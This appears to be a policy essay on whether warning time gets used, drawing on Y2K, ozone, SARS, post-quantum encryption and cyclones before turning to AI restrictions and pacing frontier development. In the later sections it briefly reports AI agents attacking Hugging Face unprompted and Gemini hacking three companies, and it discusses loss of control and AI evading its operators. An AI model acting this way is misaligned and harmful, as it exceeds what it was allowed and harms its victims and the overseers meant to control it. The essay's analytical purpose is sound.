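Suppose 20 of 100 towns have corrupt mayors, and 30% of all the towns need a levee. Honest mayors build a levee only if their town needs one, while corrupt mayors always build one.

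| | Build a levee | Do not build |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mayors | 24 | 56 |
| Corrupt mayors | 20 | 0 |

A voter who sees a new levee should raise their estimate of the chance that the mayor is corrupt from 20% to 45%, because 20 of the 44 mayors who build are corrupt. A mayor who builds nothing looks completely honest. An honest mayor who wants to be re-elected therefore has a reason not to build, even if the town needs a levee. If half of the 24 honest builders stop building, the chance that a builder is corrupt rises to 63% (20 out of 32), which gives the rest more reason to stop. Corrupt mayors who want to keep their jobs will then stop building too. Voters end up re-electing nearly everyone, although they know that their towns have too little protection.

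The evidence that voters doubt preparation will work is better than the evidence that they suspect corruption. Hartmann asked people in a part of southern Malawi that floods almost every year to choose between imaginary candidates for parliament. They rewarded efforts at relief more than efforts at preparedness. But when told that the preparations had worked, they valued them about as much as effective relief. Those who repeatedly saw preparations succeed also became more willing to reward the effort. Voters there apparently doubted that preparations would work, but Hartmann found no evidence that corruption was the reason. In the American survey, too, the danger of misspent money was one of the less persuasive arguments for preferring relief.

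### Warnings that come to nothing

Officials also decide which warnings to spend money on. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), the political scientist Erik Dahl argues that leaders are much more likely to act on specific warnings than on general ones, provided they trust the people giving them. In November 1941, Washington sent its Pacific commanders a war warning that listed the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo among the likely targets. Ten days later, the Japanese surprised the fleet at Pearl Harbor. The next spring, codebreakers told Admiral Chester Nimitz that Japan would soon attack Midway and roughly when. He believed them, sent his aircraft carriers there and won the battle.

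Critics often object that studies of intelligence failures start from a disaster and look back for the warnings officials ignored, leaving out the warnings they were right to ignore. Dahl partly avoids this problem by including attacks that intelligence helped to prevent. But nobody has a complete list of warnings about attacks that no one was planning, so it's hard to say how often even specific warnings are wrong.

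False alarms matter because responding to them costs money. Suppose a port can spend 10 million to prepare each time it receives a storm warning. If a severe storm comes and the port is unprepared, it loses 500 million, and preparing prevents the whole loss.

| | Storm follows 1% of warnings | Storm follows 5% of warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss without preparing | 5 million | 25 million |
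| Cost of preparing | 10 million | 10 million |
| Average gain from preparing | −5 million | +15 million |
| False alarms per 100 warnings | 99 | 95 |

Preparing is worthwhile only if the chance of a storm is above 2%, since 2% of 500 million is 10 million. If the chance is 1%, the port should ignore the warning, and that would still have been the right decision even if the storm came. If the chance is 5%, the port should prepare, although 95 of every 100 such warnings will be false. Most people in the port would see both kinds of warning as about equally useless.

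Even careful officials can therefore stop too early. If the port's officials at first think that 1% and 5% are equally likely to be the true figure, they estimate the risk at 3% and prepare. Each false alarm makes 1% more plausible. After 27 in a row, their estimate falls just below 2%, and stopping becomes the reasonable choice. But if the true figure is 5%, there is a 25% chance that the first 27 warnings will all be false.

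This also suggests why specific warnings get more response. A warning that gives the place and the week can raise the estimated chance of a disaster enough to justify the cost of preparing. Preparing may also cost less, because officials can protect one harbour for a week instead of the whole coast all year.

### Ways to keep the money coming

One way governments have tried to make funding depend less on public attention is to borrow the money while people still care. In January 2005, California's water department warned that the levees in the Central Valley were inadequate, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina. In 2006, 64% of voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. The measure won 67% in Los Angeles County, which would get little direct benefit from most of the work. Bonds can pay for construction long after interest has faded, but somebody still has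 to pay for maintenance. California bought its mobile hospitals in the same period and stopped maintaining them in 2011.

Reserving money for one purpose, known as ring-fencing, has only partly protected it. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy drugs and vaccines against biological and other unconventional weapons. It later moved some of the money to other health programmes, and when the ten years ended, the purchases again depended on annual budgets. In 2018 Congress allowed FEMA to set aside an amount equal to 6% of its estimated disaster grants for prevention, so that an expensive hurricane would increase the prevention budget. FEMA announced in April 2025 that it was ending the main programme funded this way, and in December a federal judge ruled that the agency had acted unlawfully.

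Grants can also make preparation more visible. In the late 1990s FEMA's Project Impact gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each to work with local businesses and residents on reducing disaster damage. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats' vote share shifted 1.9 points further in their favour in counties with the programme than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, because those counties may have differed in other ways. Any votes the programme won went to the Democrats, who had just lost the White House when the Bush administration cancelled it in February 2001. An earthquake struck near Seattle on the day of the cancellation, and the programme was later credited with limiting the damage.

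A legal duty to inspect defences can reveal decay that nobody would otherwise notice. Dutch law requires regular assessments of the main flood defences, and the one published in 2011 found that about a third did not meet the standard. The Netherlands also has a dedicated fund for improvements, so a bad result can lead to repairs. An inspection rule does little if officials can ignore it, as they did when the yearly reviews of the American medical stockpile lapsed before COVID-19.

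Insurance could give people a reason to prepare every year, because a well-protected house can be cheaper to insure. The American flood insurance programme offers discounts of up to 45% in places that do more than the minimum to reduce flood damage. But only 20% to 27% of households in high-risk areas had flood insurance in the mid-1990s, so most households there would have gained nothing from a discount. Government relief often compensates uninsured people, which gives them less reason to buy insurance.

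## What distinguishes the cases in which the time was used?

People made the best use of warning time when those who could make the repair had a strong reason to do it and already knew how. Deadlines helped them finish, and permanent organisations kept protection working through quiet years, but some successes lacked one or the other. The evidence is thin because it comes from nine cases or parts of cases, and anyone who judges them already knows how they ended.

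### Seven possible predictors

Seven features could plausibly predict whether people will use the time they have:

1. A fixed date: people know when the danger will arrive, or have accepted a firm deadline for dealing with it.
2. A finite list of tasks: somebody can write down what has to be done and tick off each item.
3. An owner who bears the loss and can make the repair: the same firm or agency would suffer from the danger and has the power to remove it.
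4. A known remedy: a method that works already exists when the work starts.
5. Public measurement of progress: outsiders can see how much has been done.
6. A body that outlives the alarm: an organisation keeps its staff and powers after the public loses interest.
7. No opponent who gains from the same delay.

The two tables below score each case. Ozone appears twice because so much changed in 1987, and Mythos Preview appears twice because companies repaired their own products much faster than open-source maintainers could handle Anthropic's reports. Taiwan and Britain both had SARS as a warning.

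| Case | Fixed date | Finite list | Owner who loses and can repair | Known remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K | Yes: 1 January 2000 | Yes: each owner's programs | Yes: owners ran the faulty systems | Yes: four-digit years or windowing |
| Ozone, 1974–86 | No: gradual damage | Partly: agreed only for spray cans | No: producers profited from CFCs | Partly: for spray cans |
| Ozone, from 1987 | Yes: treaty deadlines | Yes: named chemicals and uses | Partly: the treaty gave producers a reason to switch | Partly: many came after the treaty |
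| Taiwan after SARS | No | Partly: laws, beds, border checks | Yes: the government | Yes: tracing and isolation |
| Britain after SARS | No | Partly: a list made for influenza | Yes: the government | Yes, but missing from the main plan |
| Britain after Munich | No | Partly: known shortages | Yes: the government | Partly: radar and fighters |
| GPT-2 | Partly: a loose release schedule | No: no agreed defences | No: OpenAI did not run the websites at risk | No: the detector was too weak |
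| Mythos Preview, companies' own products | No: only forecasts | Yes: flaws found in each product | Yes: Mozilla, for example | Yes: patches |
| Mythos Preview, open source | No: only forecasts | No: it grew faster than the repairs | Partly: users bear most of the loss | Yes: patches |

| Case | Public measurement | Body that outlives the alarm | No opponent who gains | Did people use the time? |
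|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K | Yes: grades for US agencies | No: the Y2K bodies closed | Yes | Yes, with some waste |
| Ozone, 1974–86 | No: nobody tracked substitutes | No: DuPont stopped its research | Partly: foreign producers gained sales | Only on spray cans |
| Ozone, from 1987 | Yes: reports and air samples | Yes: the treaty's panels and fund | Yes: trade rules shut out rivals | Yes |
| Taiwan after SARS | No: the main index left it out | Yes: its disease agency | Yes | Yes |
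| Britain after SARS | Misleading: it ranked second in the world | Partly: planners moved to Brexit work | Yes | Mostly not |
| Britain after Munich | No: military secrets | Yes: the armed services | No: Germany rearmed too | Yes in the air, but probably at a net loss |
| GPT-2 | Partly: OpenAI's own reports | No: OpenAI soon changed its method | No: others could build a copy | Mostly for research |
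| Mythos Preview, companies' own products | Partly: some announced their fixes | Yes: permanent security teams | No: attackers' models improve | Yes, where results are known |
| Mythos Preview, open source | Yes: Anthropic's dashboard | Partly: small, often unpaid teams | No: attackers' models improve | For about one reported flaw in eight |

Several of these scores are debatable. For example, the British government counts as an owner after SARS because it could have paid for a testing system and would have taken the blame for an epidemic. But no single official was in that position, so "partly" would also be a fair score instead of "yes".

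### What each predictor explains

In the Mythos Preview case, the difference in who was responsible for the software best explains why Mozilla and the open-source maintainers responded differently. Both had help from the same model in the same year, and both could write patches. But Mozilla had paid staff and would have lost users if attackers had exploited Firefox, while many maintainers are volunteers who would lose little themselves. A reason and the power to act are not always enough, though. Many French hospitals had both and never built up their own stocks of masks.

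A fixed date seems to affect when people work more than whether they do. Computer owners knew the date of the Y2K fault for decades but did most of the repairs in the last few years before it. Ozone depletion had no natural deadline, so governments set one, and companies took it seriously. Taiwan prepared well with no date to work toward.

Whether there was a list of tasks helps explain the GPT-2 case, where most of the nine months went into finding out what the problem was. A finite list can still be wrong, as Britain's was after Exercise Cygnus.

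In the early ozone case, the availability of a known remedy explains a difference that the other features do not. The same companies faced the same warning about spray cans and refrigerators, but they replaced CFCs only in spray cans, where a cheap substitute such as butane was already available. However, sometimes a remedy is unknown only because nobody has looked for one, as with the cleaning of circuit boards.

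Public measurement reveals failures that would otherwise stay hidden, but it does not ensure that they are fixed. Air samples exposed the illegal production of CFC-11, whereas French officials kept counting masks that no longer worked. Anthropic's dashboard shows the open-source backlog in more detail than most companies publish about their own products, yet the backlog has kept growing.

A permanent body matters most when the wait is long, as in Taiwan, which needed one for 17 years. The Y2K offices could close in 2000, although someone still had to replace the windowed programs before their pivot years arrived.

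The presence of an opponent explains whether using the time was enough, not whether a society used it. Britain built radar stations and fighters after Munich but probably still became weaker relative to Germany, which gained more strength. An opponent also can't explain why some societies succeeded and others failed in the cases that had none. Taiwan and Britain faced the same virus, with no opponent who could benefit from their preparations or neglect.

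### Same danger, different results

The split cases are the most useful because the response changed while the danger stayed the same. DuPont had no research programme in 1983 but was giving up CFCs altogether in 1990. CFCs affected ozone in the same way in both years, so chemistry cannot explain the change. Between those years, governments had added deadlines, technical panels and trade rules.

They added them all within a few years, so the comparison cannot show which one mattered most. The ozone hole had also frightened the public during those years. The order of events helps a little, because DuPont changed sides before the treaty or its panels existed.

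Taiwan and Britain make a cleaner comparison in some respects. Neither knew when the next epidemic would come, both had governments able to act, and contact tracing and isolation had stopped SARS before either wrote its plans. The differences in the tables are that Taiwan gave one agency lasting emergency powers and prepared for another SARS, while Britain prepared for influenza and moved its planners to other work.

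But SARS killed dozens of people in Taiwan and barely affected Britain. Painful experience, which is not among the seven predictors, could explain why Taiwan had both a strong agency and the right plan. Canada's result suggests that experience is not enough, and Britain's result suggests that a warning from abroad is easy to misread.

### A test: replacing the encryption that quantum computers could break

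A pattern drawn from nine cases should be tested on other cases. One is the replacement of today's public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key and check each other's identity. A powerful enough quantum computer could break the methods most computers use now. No such machine is known to exist, but Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, told American agencies that one might appear in the coming decade. National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue* reports that Google thinks it could come as early as 2029, while many experts expect it in the 2030s.

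Some secrets are already in danger, because a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them once a quantum computer can break the encryption. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 15 years and such a computer arrives in 2035. Any record sent after 2020 is exposed, because it must stay secret past 2035. If the hospital changes its encryption in 2030, five years before the computer arrives, ten years of records are still exposed.

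Governments have set deadlines although no one knows when the danger will arrive. The American deadlines come from Vought's memorandum and from the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an order President Trump signed on 22 June. The British deadlines are guidance from the NCSC, the country's cyber security agency.

| By | American civilian agencies | Britain |
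|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Finish listing systems and begin early changes | Find what needs replacing and make a plan |
| End of 2030 | New key agreement in the most sensitive systems | Finish the most urgent upgrades |
| End of 2031 | New digital signatures in the same systems | |
| 2035 | All remaining systems | All systems |

The American standards agency, NIST, published the first replacement methods in August 2024. Under its final timetable, organisations following its standards should weigh the risk of using the old methods after 2030 and must stop using them after 2035. According to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026), NIST noted that earlier changes of this kind had taken 10 to 20 years.

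Of the seven predictors, this case has official dates, a known remedy, public measurement of websites, permanent agencies in charge, and an opponent, since spies can record more messages with every year of delay. Its list of tasks is weak. The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* cites an October 2026 finding by congressional auditors that agencies had not prepared adequately and, for example, had not identified all their vulnerable systems.

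It is also unclear when a task counts as finished. Goldberg and Voci point out in *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone* that the order never defines "transition". A server might support the new method but still accept the old one, so an attacker could force the connection back to the old one. Both work for Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites and sells security services, but the gap is plain from the order's text.

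The cases differ most in who is responsible for making the change. Some websites leave their encryption to a large company such as Cloudflare, which can change millions of sites at once, while others run their own. If this difference matters as much as the earlier cases suggest, the first group should be far ahead of the second in changing their encryption.

Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tried to connect to a million popular websites from 11 places around the world, three times over eight months. They kept the 684,494 sites that responded every time. By March 2026, 49% of these used a quantum-resistant key by default, up from 31% in July 2025. The share was over 75% among sites whose encryption a hosting company probably managed, and under 10% among sites that probably managed their own.

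They also tested the effect of deadlines, by comparing places that aim to finish in 2030 or 2031 with those that have later targets.

| Websites using the new keys, March 2026 | Target of 2030–31 | Later target |
|---|---|---|
| All sites tested | 32.4% | 45.7% |
| Sites that manage their own encryption | 9.6% | 8.4% |
| Sites hosted by Cloudflare | 93.5% | 94.1% |

The places with earlier deadlines were behind overall, but only because fewer of their sites used the large hosting companies. Among similar sites, the deadline made almost no difference. This is only weak evidence so far against the idea that a fixed date helps, because most of the deadlines were advisory, all were years away, and the study came before Trump's order. American agencies were far from ready for Y2K less than three years before it arrived, yet they finished almost all the work in time.

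Other measurements show that the easy part of the work makes overall progress look greater than it is. A visit to most large sites uses two connections, one from the visitor to a company like Cloudflare and another from there to the site's own server. Cloudflare's *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (2026) puts post-quantum protection of the visitor's connection at under 3% at the start of 2024 and over 60% in February 2026. By the summer it had passed two-thirds. *Automatic Key Exchange*, by Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit, reports that only 12.8% of servers supported the new keys on the second connection in 2026, up from 0.5% in 2023.

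Haque, Vinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Assessment of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in TLS*, contacted servers directly, using 10,000 addresses for each of seven services. They found support for post-quantum keys on 9.1% of web servers and on fewer than 1% of mail and remote-access servers. About 17% of technology companies running web servers had at least one that supported the new keys. The share was near zero in utilities and healthcare, even though hospitals hold records that must stay secret for decades.

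The move to quantum-resistant digital signatures has barely started. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found no site that used them. The new signatures are larger, and no single owner can make the switch alone because browsers, servers and the authorities that issue certificates all have to change together. The switch is also less urgent than replacing encryption, because forging a signature requires a working quantum computer, whereas a spy can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once such a computer exists.

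The test therefore supports the third predictor but suggests it needs revision. A hosting company loses little if a spy eventually reads a hospital's records. It changed its customers' encryption anyway, because the change had little downside (the typical connection became no slower) and security is part of what it sells. Being able to repair many people's systems easily may matter more than bearing the loss.

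Late in 2026, the American NSA published an advisory about a threat to some of the cryptography in use. The NCSC responded by urging organisations with valuable data to finish their most urgent work by 1 January 2031, but it did not bring the deadline forward.

### A test: cyclones in Bangladesh

Bangladesh also had no date to prepare for, but severe cyclones form in the Bay of Bengal every few years and push a surge of seawater over its low, crowded coast. The death tolls are approximate, especially the oldest.

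| Cyclone | Deaths in what is now Bangladesh |
|---|---|
| Bhola, 1970 | 300,000 to 500,000 |
| Gorky, 1991 | About 140,000 |
| Sidr, 2007 | 3,400 to 4,200 |
| Aila, 2009 | About 190 |
| Amphan, 2020 | About 25 |

After the 1970 cyclone, Bangladesh's government and the Red Crescent set up the Cyclone Preparedness Programme, whose volunteers go between villages with flags and megaphones telling people to leave. Bangladesh therefore had a permanent organisation and a remedy, evacuation, when another cyclone struck in 1991, but about 140,000 people still died. In a survey of 1,123 people that Bern and colleagues published in 1993, about 22% of those who did not reach a brick or concrete building died, while everyone who reached one survived. The sample was not random, but the difference is too large for that to explain it. This suggests that warnings were of limited use to people with nowhere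 safe to go.

The villagers bore the loss but could not afford concrete shelters. The number of shelters grew from a few hundred in 1991 to more than 2,000 by 2007 because the government and foreign donors could pay for them. This fits the idea that the power to repair matters, and it also shows that a permanent body can leave half of its job undone for 20 years.

Shelters and warnings explain only part of the fall in deaths. The geographer Bimal Paul, who studied Sidr, gave them much of the credit but also found that the storm had come ashore at a fortunate time and in a place partly protected by a mangrove forest. Aila and Amphan were also weaker than Gorky when they reached Bangladesh. Neighbouring Myanmar offers a better comparison. Cyclone Nargis hit its Irrawaddy delta in May 2008, six months after Sidr, and left about 138,000 people dead or missing. The delta had few shelters and little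 organised evacuation, but its people also had less experience of such storms, so the difference in deaths is not due to preparation alone.

Repeated storms seem to have prompted preparation as a deadline would. Each storm tested the system, and villages that had lost people in the last one did not need persuading. Many of the shelters also serve as schools, so people are there every day and notice a broken door. Everyday use is not among the seven predictors, but it may belong there. Taiwan's health insurance database was also in everyday use, unlike the masks in French and American warehouses.

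### What "Late lessons from early warnings" found

The European Environment Agency has collected a larger set of histories, mostly about chemicals and other hazards to health and nature. The first volume, published in 2001, covered 14 cases, from asbestos to "mad cow" disease. It examined whether people could have acted early enough to prevent harm, and drew twelve lessons, according to the introduction to the second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (European Environment Agency, 2013). The second volume added 20 cases (IISD, 2013).

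Several of the European Environment Agency's twelve lessons overlap with the seven predictors. The agency advised governments to monitor for early warnings over long periods, look for alternatives to a risky product, and keep regulators independent of the industries they regulate. It also warned against putting off action to wait for more research. In some of the cases, officials had ignored clear evidence and could not blame uncertainty, according to the agency's *EEA draws key lessons from history on using precaution in policy-making* (2002).

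The 2013 volume was blunter. The Guardian's *Europe 'has failed to learn from environmental disasters'* (2013) reports its claims that acting on early warnings could have saved thousands of lives and that industry had worked to undermine regulation. The claim about industry fits DuPont's conduct before 1986, but ozone was one of the agency's own cases, so the two sets of evidence are not fully independent.

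The collection covers why people start late more fully than what they do once they have started. As its title indicates, its cases were chosen mainly from warnings that proved right and came too late, so they cannot show how often early warnings are wrong. One chapter of the 2013 volume examined 88 supposed false alarms and classified only four as false alarms. Critics of regulation had picked out most of the 88, so this result is not the rate at which warnings prove false, but it does suggest that people call warnings false too readily.

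### How far to trust the pattern

Seven predictors are too many to test on nine cases. If the "yes" and "no" entries in the tables were decided by coin toss, any one predictor would match the results in at least seven of the nine cases about 9% of the time. The chance that at least one of the seven would do so is 1 − 0.91⁷, or about 48%. A good match in the tables is therefore weak evidence unless there is another reason to believe it, such as the comparison between Mozilla and the volunteers.

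The cases are also famous, so they are probably not a representative sample. Historians write about Munich because a war followed, and about Y2K because many people expected a disaster. Nobody has a list of the dangers that a competent office dealt with quietly, or of those that never arrived and left no record. If most quiet successes had no deadline and no public measurement, the tables would exaggerate how much those features help.

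Hindsight probably affects the scores as well. A British planner in 2015 might have called tracing and isolation a remedy for a different disease, but they are easy to call a "known remedy" now that Taiwan has used them successfully. Outcome bias would also raise scores, turning a "partly" into a "yes" wherever things went well.

The best protection against hindsight bias is to score a case before it ends. Anyone can do this with the post-quantum deadlines by scoring each American agency now and comparing its score with what it has finished by the end of 2031.

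## Would time gained by restricting AI be used?

People would probably use the time well against some dangers and poorly against others. Defences against AI-aided hacking, at least in large companies, have many of the features that went with good use of time in earlier cases. Defences against biological attack have fewer. Work on keeping control of AI systems has the fewest, although its supporters ask for the most time.

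### Can a restriction last?

Toner distinguishes rules aimed at the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at any given time, from rules aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Frontier models stay expensive, so a government has only a few companies to watch, but a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper. Toner compares this to a nuclear bomb that needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

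Toner therefore supports restrictions only as a way to lengthen the adaptation buffer, and wants governments to use that time for defensive work. Against hacking, they could train the operators of critical infrastructure and build the best models' abilities into security software before attackers get those abilities. Against biological attack, they could screen DNA orders, develop vaccines that work against many viruses, and stockpile protective equipment. She calls these lists a sketch because she is not an expert in either field. She also admits that the plan may fail if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years.

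In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and small hostile states permanently. Governments would track advanced chips, developers would guard their models against theft, and safeguards would stop users from getting help with attacks. A short delay is of little use if defences cannot catch up, and Hendrycks and his co-authors think attackers have a lasting advantage in both cyberattacks and biological attacks. Power and water systems can go unpatched for years or decades, because they must run without interruption or because the software's maker has gone out of business. A new virus could spread widely before anyone had a treatment.

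The two sides disagree about whether a restriction can last and whether defences can catch up. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to uranium because both are physical things that inspectors can count. Toner replies that counting works for the hundreds of thousands of chips that train a frontier model, but not for eight chips in somebody's basement. GPT-2's history supports her, since copying the full-size model cost about $50,000 in computing in 2019, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy did it for about $672 in 2024. But Hendrycks and colleagues could still be right that old power stations are slow to protect, in which case the restriction would fail before the defences were ready.

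### Ordinary policy

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect restrictions to gain a few months at most. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that governments should spend their effort on resilience, through ordinary laws and budgets. They set a higher bar for an intervention the more it has of three features:

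- It acts on harm that people expect but nobody has demonstrated.
- It restricts people who did not cause the harm.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through emergency powers.

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that, for years, free tools have found software flaws faster than any person could. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had better access to their own systems. This is encouraging, but people mostly still had to turn the flaws into working attacks themselves, and Claude Mythos Preview improved most at that step. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that earlier changes were painful, and that 15-year-olds once brought down major shopping sites.

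Bernardi and colleagues suggest identifying defensive tasks by looking for places to interrupt the chain of events between a capability and the damage it does. For example, a criminal might use AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving away secret files.

| Type of measure | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make the attempt harder | Keep staff contact details private |
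| Defence | Make the attempt fail | Train staff, and let very few people open the files |
| Remedy | Limit the damage if it succeeds | Plant false documents among the real ones |

Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing AI in stages because it gives society more time to respond to its risks. Someone then has to assess the risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked, and repeat this as AI changes. Bernardi and colleagues warn that people may not act even when they understand a danger. Measures against smoking, for example, took decades.

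Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments neglect this work because resilience requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and many others to act together, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. If they are right, restrictions will appeal most to the governments that are worst at using the time gained.

### Slowing the frontier

The proposals above mostly concern who can get a dangerous model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls for companies to build more capable models more slowly, because AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors and because OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

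Developers would mostly use the time for their own work. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists four uses: more careful operations, alignment (making models behave as people intend), interpretability (understanding what happens inside them) and longer testing. Amodei also mentions time for public debate.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted developers and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules that independent experts would audit. The signatories included Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, critics such as Timnit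 Gebru and Emily Bender objected that the letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored the misuse already happening. No leading company announced such a pause.

Amodei did not sign the letter, and still thinks the idea made little sense then. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a good reason to doubt that six months would have produced much alignment research, but a weaker objection to the letter's other aim, because companies can write rules and admit auditors without a powerful model. Anthropic and OpenAI did not promise to let outside evaluators work inside them until September 2026.

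Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable" but proposes a law that would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait and has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks.

These measures might gain much less than a year. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports estimates from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. The six-week training delay would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. These are middle estimates from a very uncertain model. Lifland wants an immediate pause followed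 by an international agreement, because he thinks it will take many years to learn how to build far more capable AI safely.

### Applying the predictors to three dangers

The table applies the seven predictors from the earlier cases to AI. These answers are forecasts, so hindsight cannot distort them, but they may be wrong.

| Predictor | AI-aided hacking | AI-aided biological attack | Loss of control |
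|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | No | No | No |
| Finite list of tasks | Partly: the list of flaws keeps growing | Partly: clear for DNA orders, less so for new vaccines | No: researchers are still working out the tasks |
| Owner who loses and can repair | Yes in large firms, less so in small hospitals | Partly: DNA suppliers can screen, but the public bears the loss | Partly: developers can act, but everyone bears the loss |
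| Known remedy | Mostly: patches, backups, disconnection | Partly: screening, masks, monitoring | No: only partial safeguards |
| Public measurement | Partly: patches, but rarely installation | Little | Little: mostly companies' own reports |
| Body that outlives the alarm | Partly: security teams and agencies | Partly: health agencies with unsteady budgets | Partly: safety teams that companies can reassign |
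| No opponent who gains | No | No, though natural outbreaks have none | Only if every leading developer slows down |

To use extra time against hacking, software makers would need to write patches, and whoever runs the computers would need to install them. Large companies will probably use the time well, as Mozilla did with Firefox. Small hospitals and water companies would lose a great deal in an attack but have few people to prevent one. Kapoor and Narayanan want friendly experts with AI tools to attack such organisations' systems and report the weaknesses. Repeating the attack later would show whether anyone had fixed the weaknesses.

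Some old machines will never get a patch, so their owners would have to replace or disconnect them. Bernardi and colleagues also suggest backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid. Both would help even if an attack succeeded, and an inspector could easily watch a drill.

**Biological attack.** An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information from a chatbot, so there are several chances to stop an attack outside the AI model. DNA suppliers could quickly help by screening orders, and governments could test them by placing disguised orders and publishing the share that each supplier refused. But a virus copies itself, so one missed order might be enough for an attack, and health agencies would still need disease monitoring and protective equipment. Governments let these kinds of preparation lapse before COVID-19.

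Such defences also work against natural outbreaks, so spending on them would not be wasted if no attack came. Toner thought this adaptation buffer had already opened when she wrote, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. The American government has since missed its own deadline for new rules on DNA orders, and more time would not have helped much if officials did not write them.

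AI developers would do most of the work on loss of control, and nobody has a complete list of what needs doing. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "wicked" problem, one without a clear finishing point, in which each solution can create new difficulties. Much of the delay might go into finding out what the problem is, as it did with GPT-2. Amodei reasonably replies that today's models can misbehave in ways researchers can study, which gives researchers much more to work with than they had in 2023.

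Toner does not apply her argument to this danger. She notes that societies have often adapted to people misusing new tools, but have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues include a gradual form of the danger, in which institutions hand over more decisions because AI seems more efficient. They suggest audits, protection for whistleblowers, and human approval for the most serious decisions. Those measures suit a company that relies too much on software, but would do less against a system deliberately evading its operators.

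It is also hard to find out what developers have done. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission about Anthropic's safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed in September 2026, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May.

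Outside evaluators, who had begun work at Anthropic by November 2026, could make such omissions harder. But the blogger Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not let evaluators see everything an employee can, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that anyone can write rules for risk reports that a determined company could not game.

One advantage of slowing development over restricting access is that a dangerous system nobody has built yet cannot use the delay to get stronger. But rival developers can use the delay to advance, so this advantage depends on all the leading developers slowing down.

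### Could a delay do more harm than good?

Some critics of delay expect it to make people complacent. Chamberlain saw less need to hurry after Munich, and DuPont stopped its research on CFC substitutes once the threat of regulation faded. But neither delay came with a list of tasks or a public count of progress, and the 1987 treaty deadlines had the opposite effect on DuPont. A restriction is less likely to make people complacent if the law that creates it also funds the defensive work. Otherwise, officials can take credit for the restriction without making hospitals any better prepared.

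Attackers and rivals can also use the time. Criminals can practise with older models while they wait, so defenders gain an advantage only if they get something attackers lack, such as early access to the new model. The problem is harder between countries. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States lost one to two years while China kept its pace, the result would range from a tie to an 18-month Chinese lead.

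This is why Amodei combines his proposal with limits on chip exports, stronger protection against theft and talks with China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes the first reactions, in which President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's state-run *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Later that month, however, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. It might help them build trust, but it does not slow AI development.

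A known end date could cause a rush. Developers might keep improving their models during the restriction and release them all on the day it ended, and defenders might leave their work to the last month, as many computer owners did before Y2K. But without an end date, whoever controls the restriction can declare the work finished whenever that suits them. Releasing models to one group of users at a time would reduce the rush while keeping the end date.

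Supporters of delay reply that without it there would be even less preparation. This is probably true where defenders get early access, since they can repair flaws before attackers can find them as easily. It is less certain elsewhere, because harm can also prompt people to act. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage before patching improved and browsers became safer. Learning from harm may be tolerable when the harm is a broken website, but few people would choose to do so when it is an engineered pandemic.

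Whether extra time is used also depends on how quickly institutions act. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If he is right, a few extra months will mostly help organisations that already have a plan, money and staff.

### A restriction that outsiders could check

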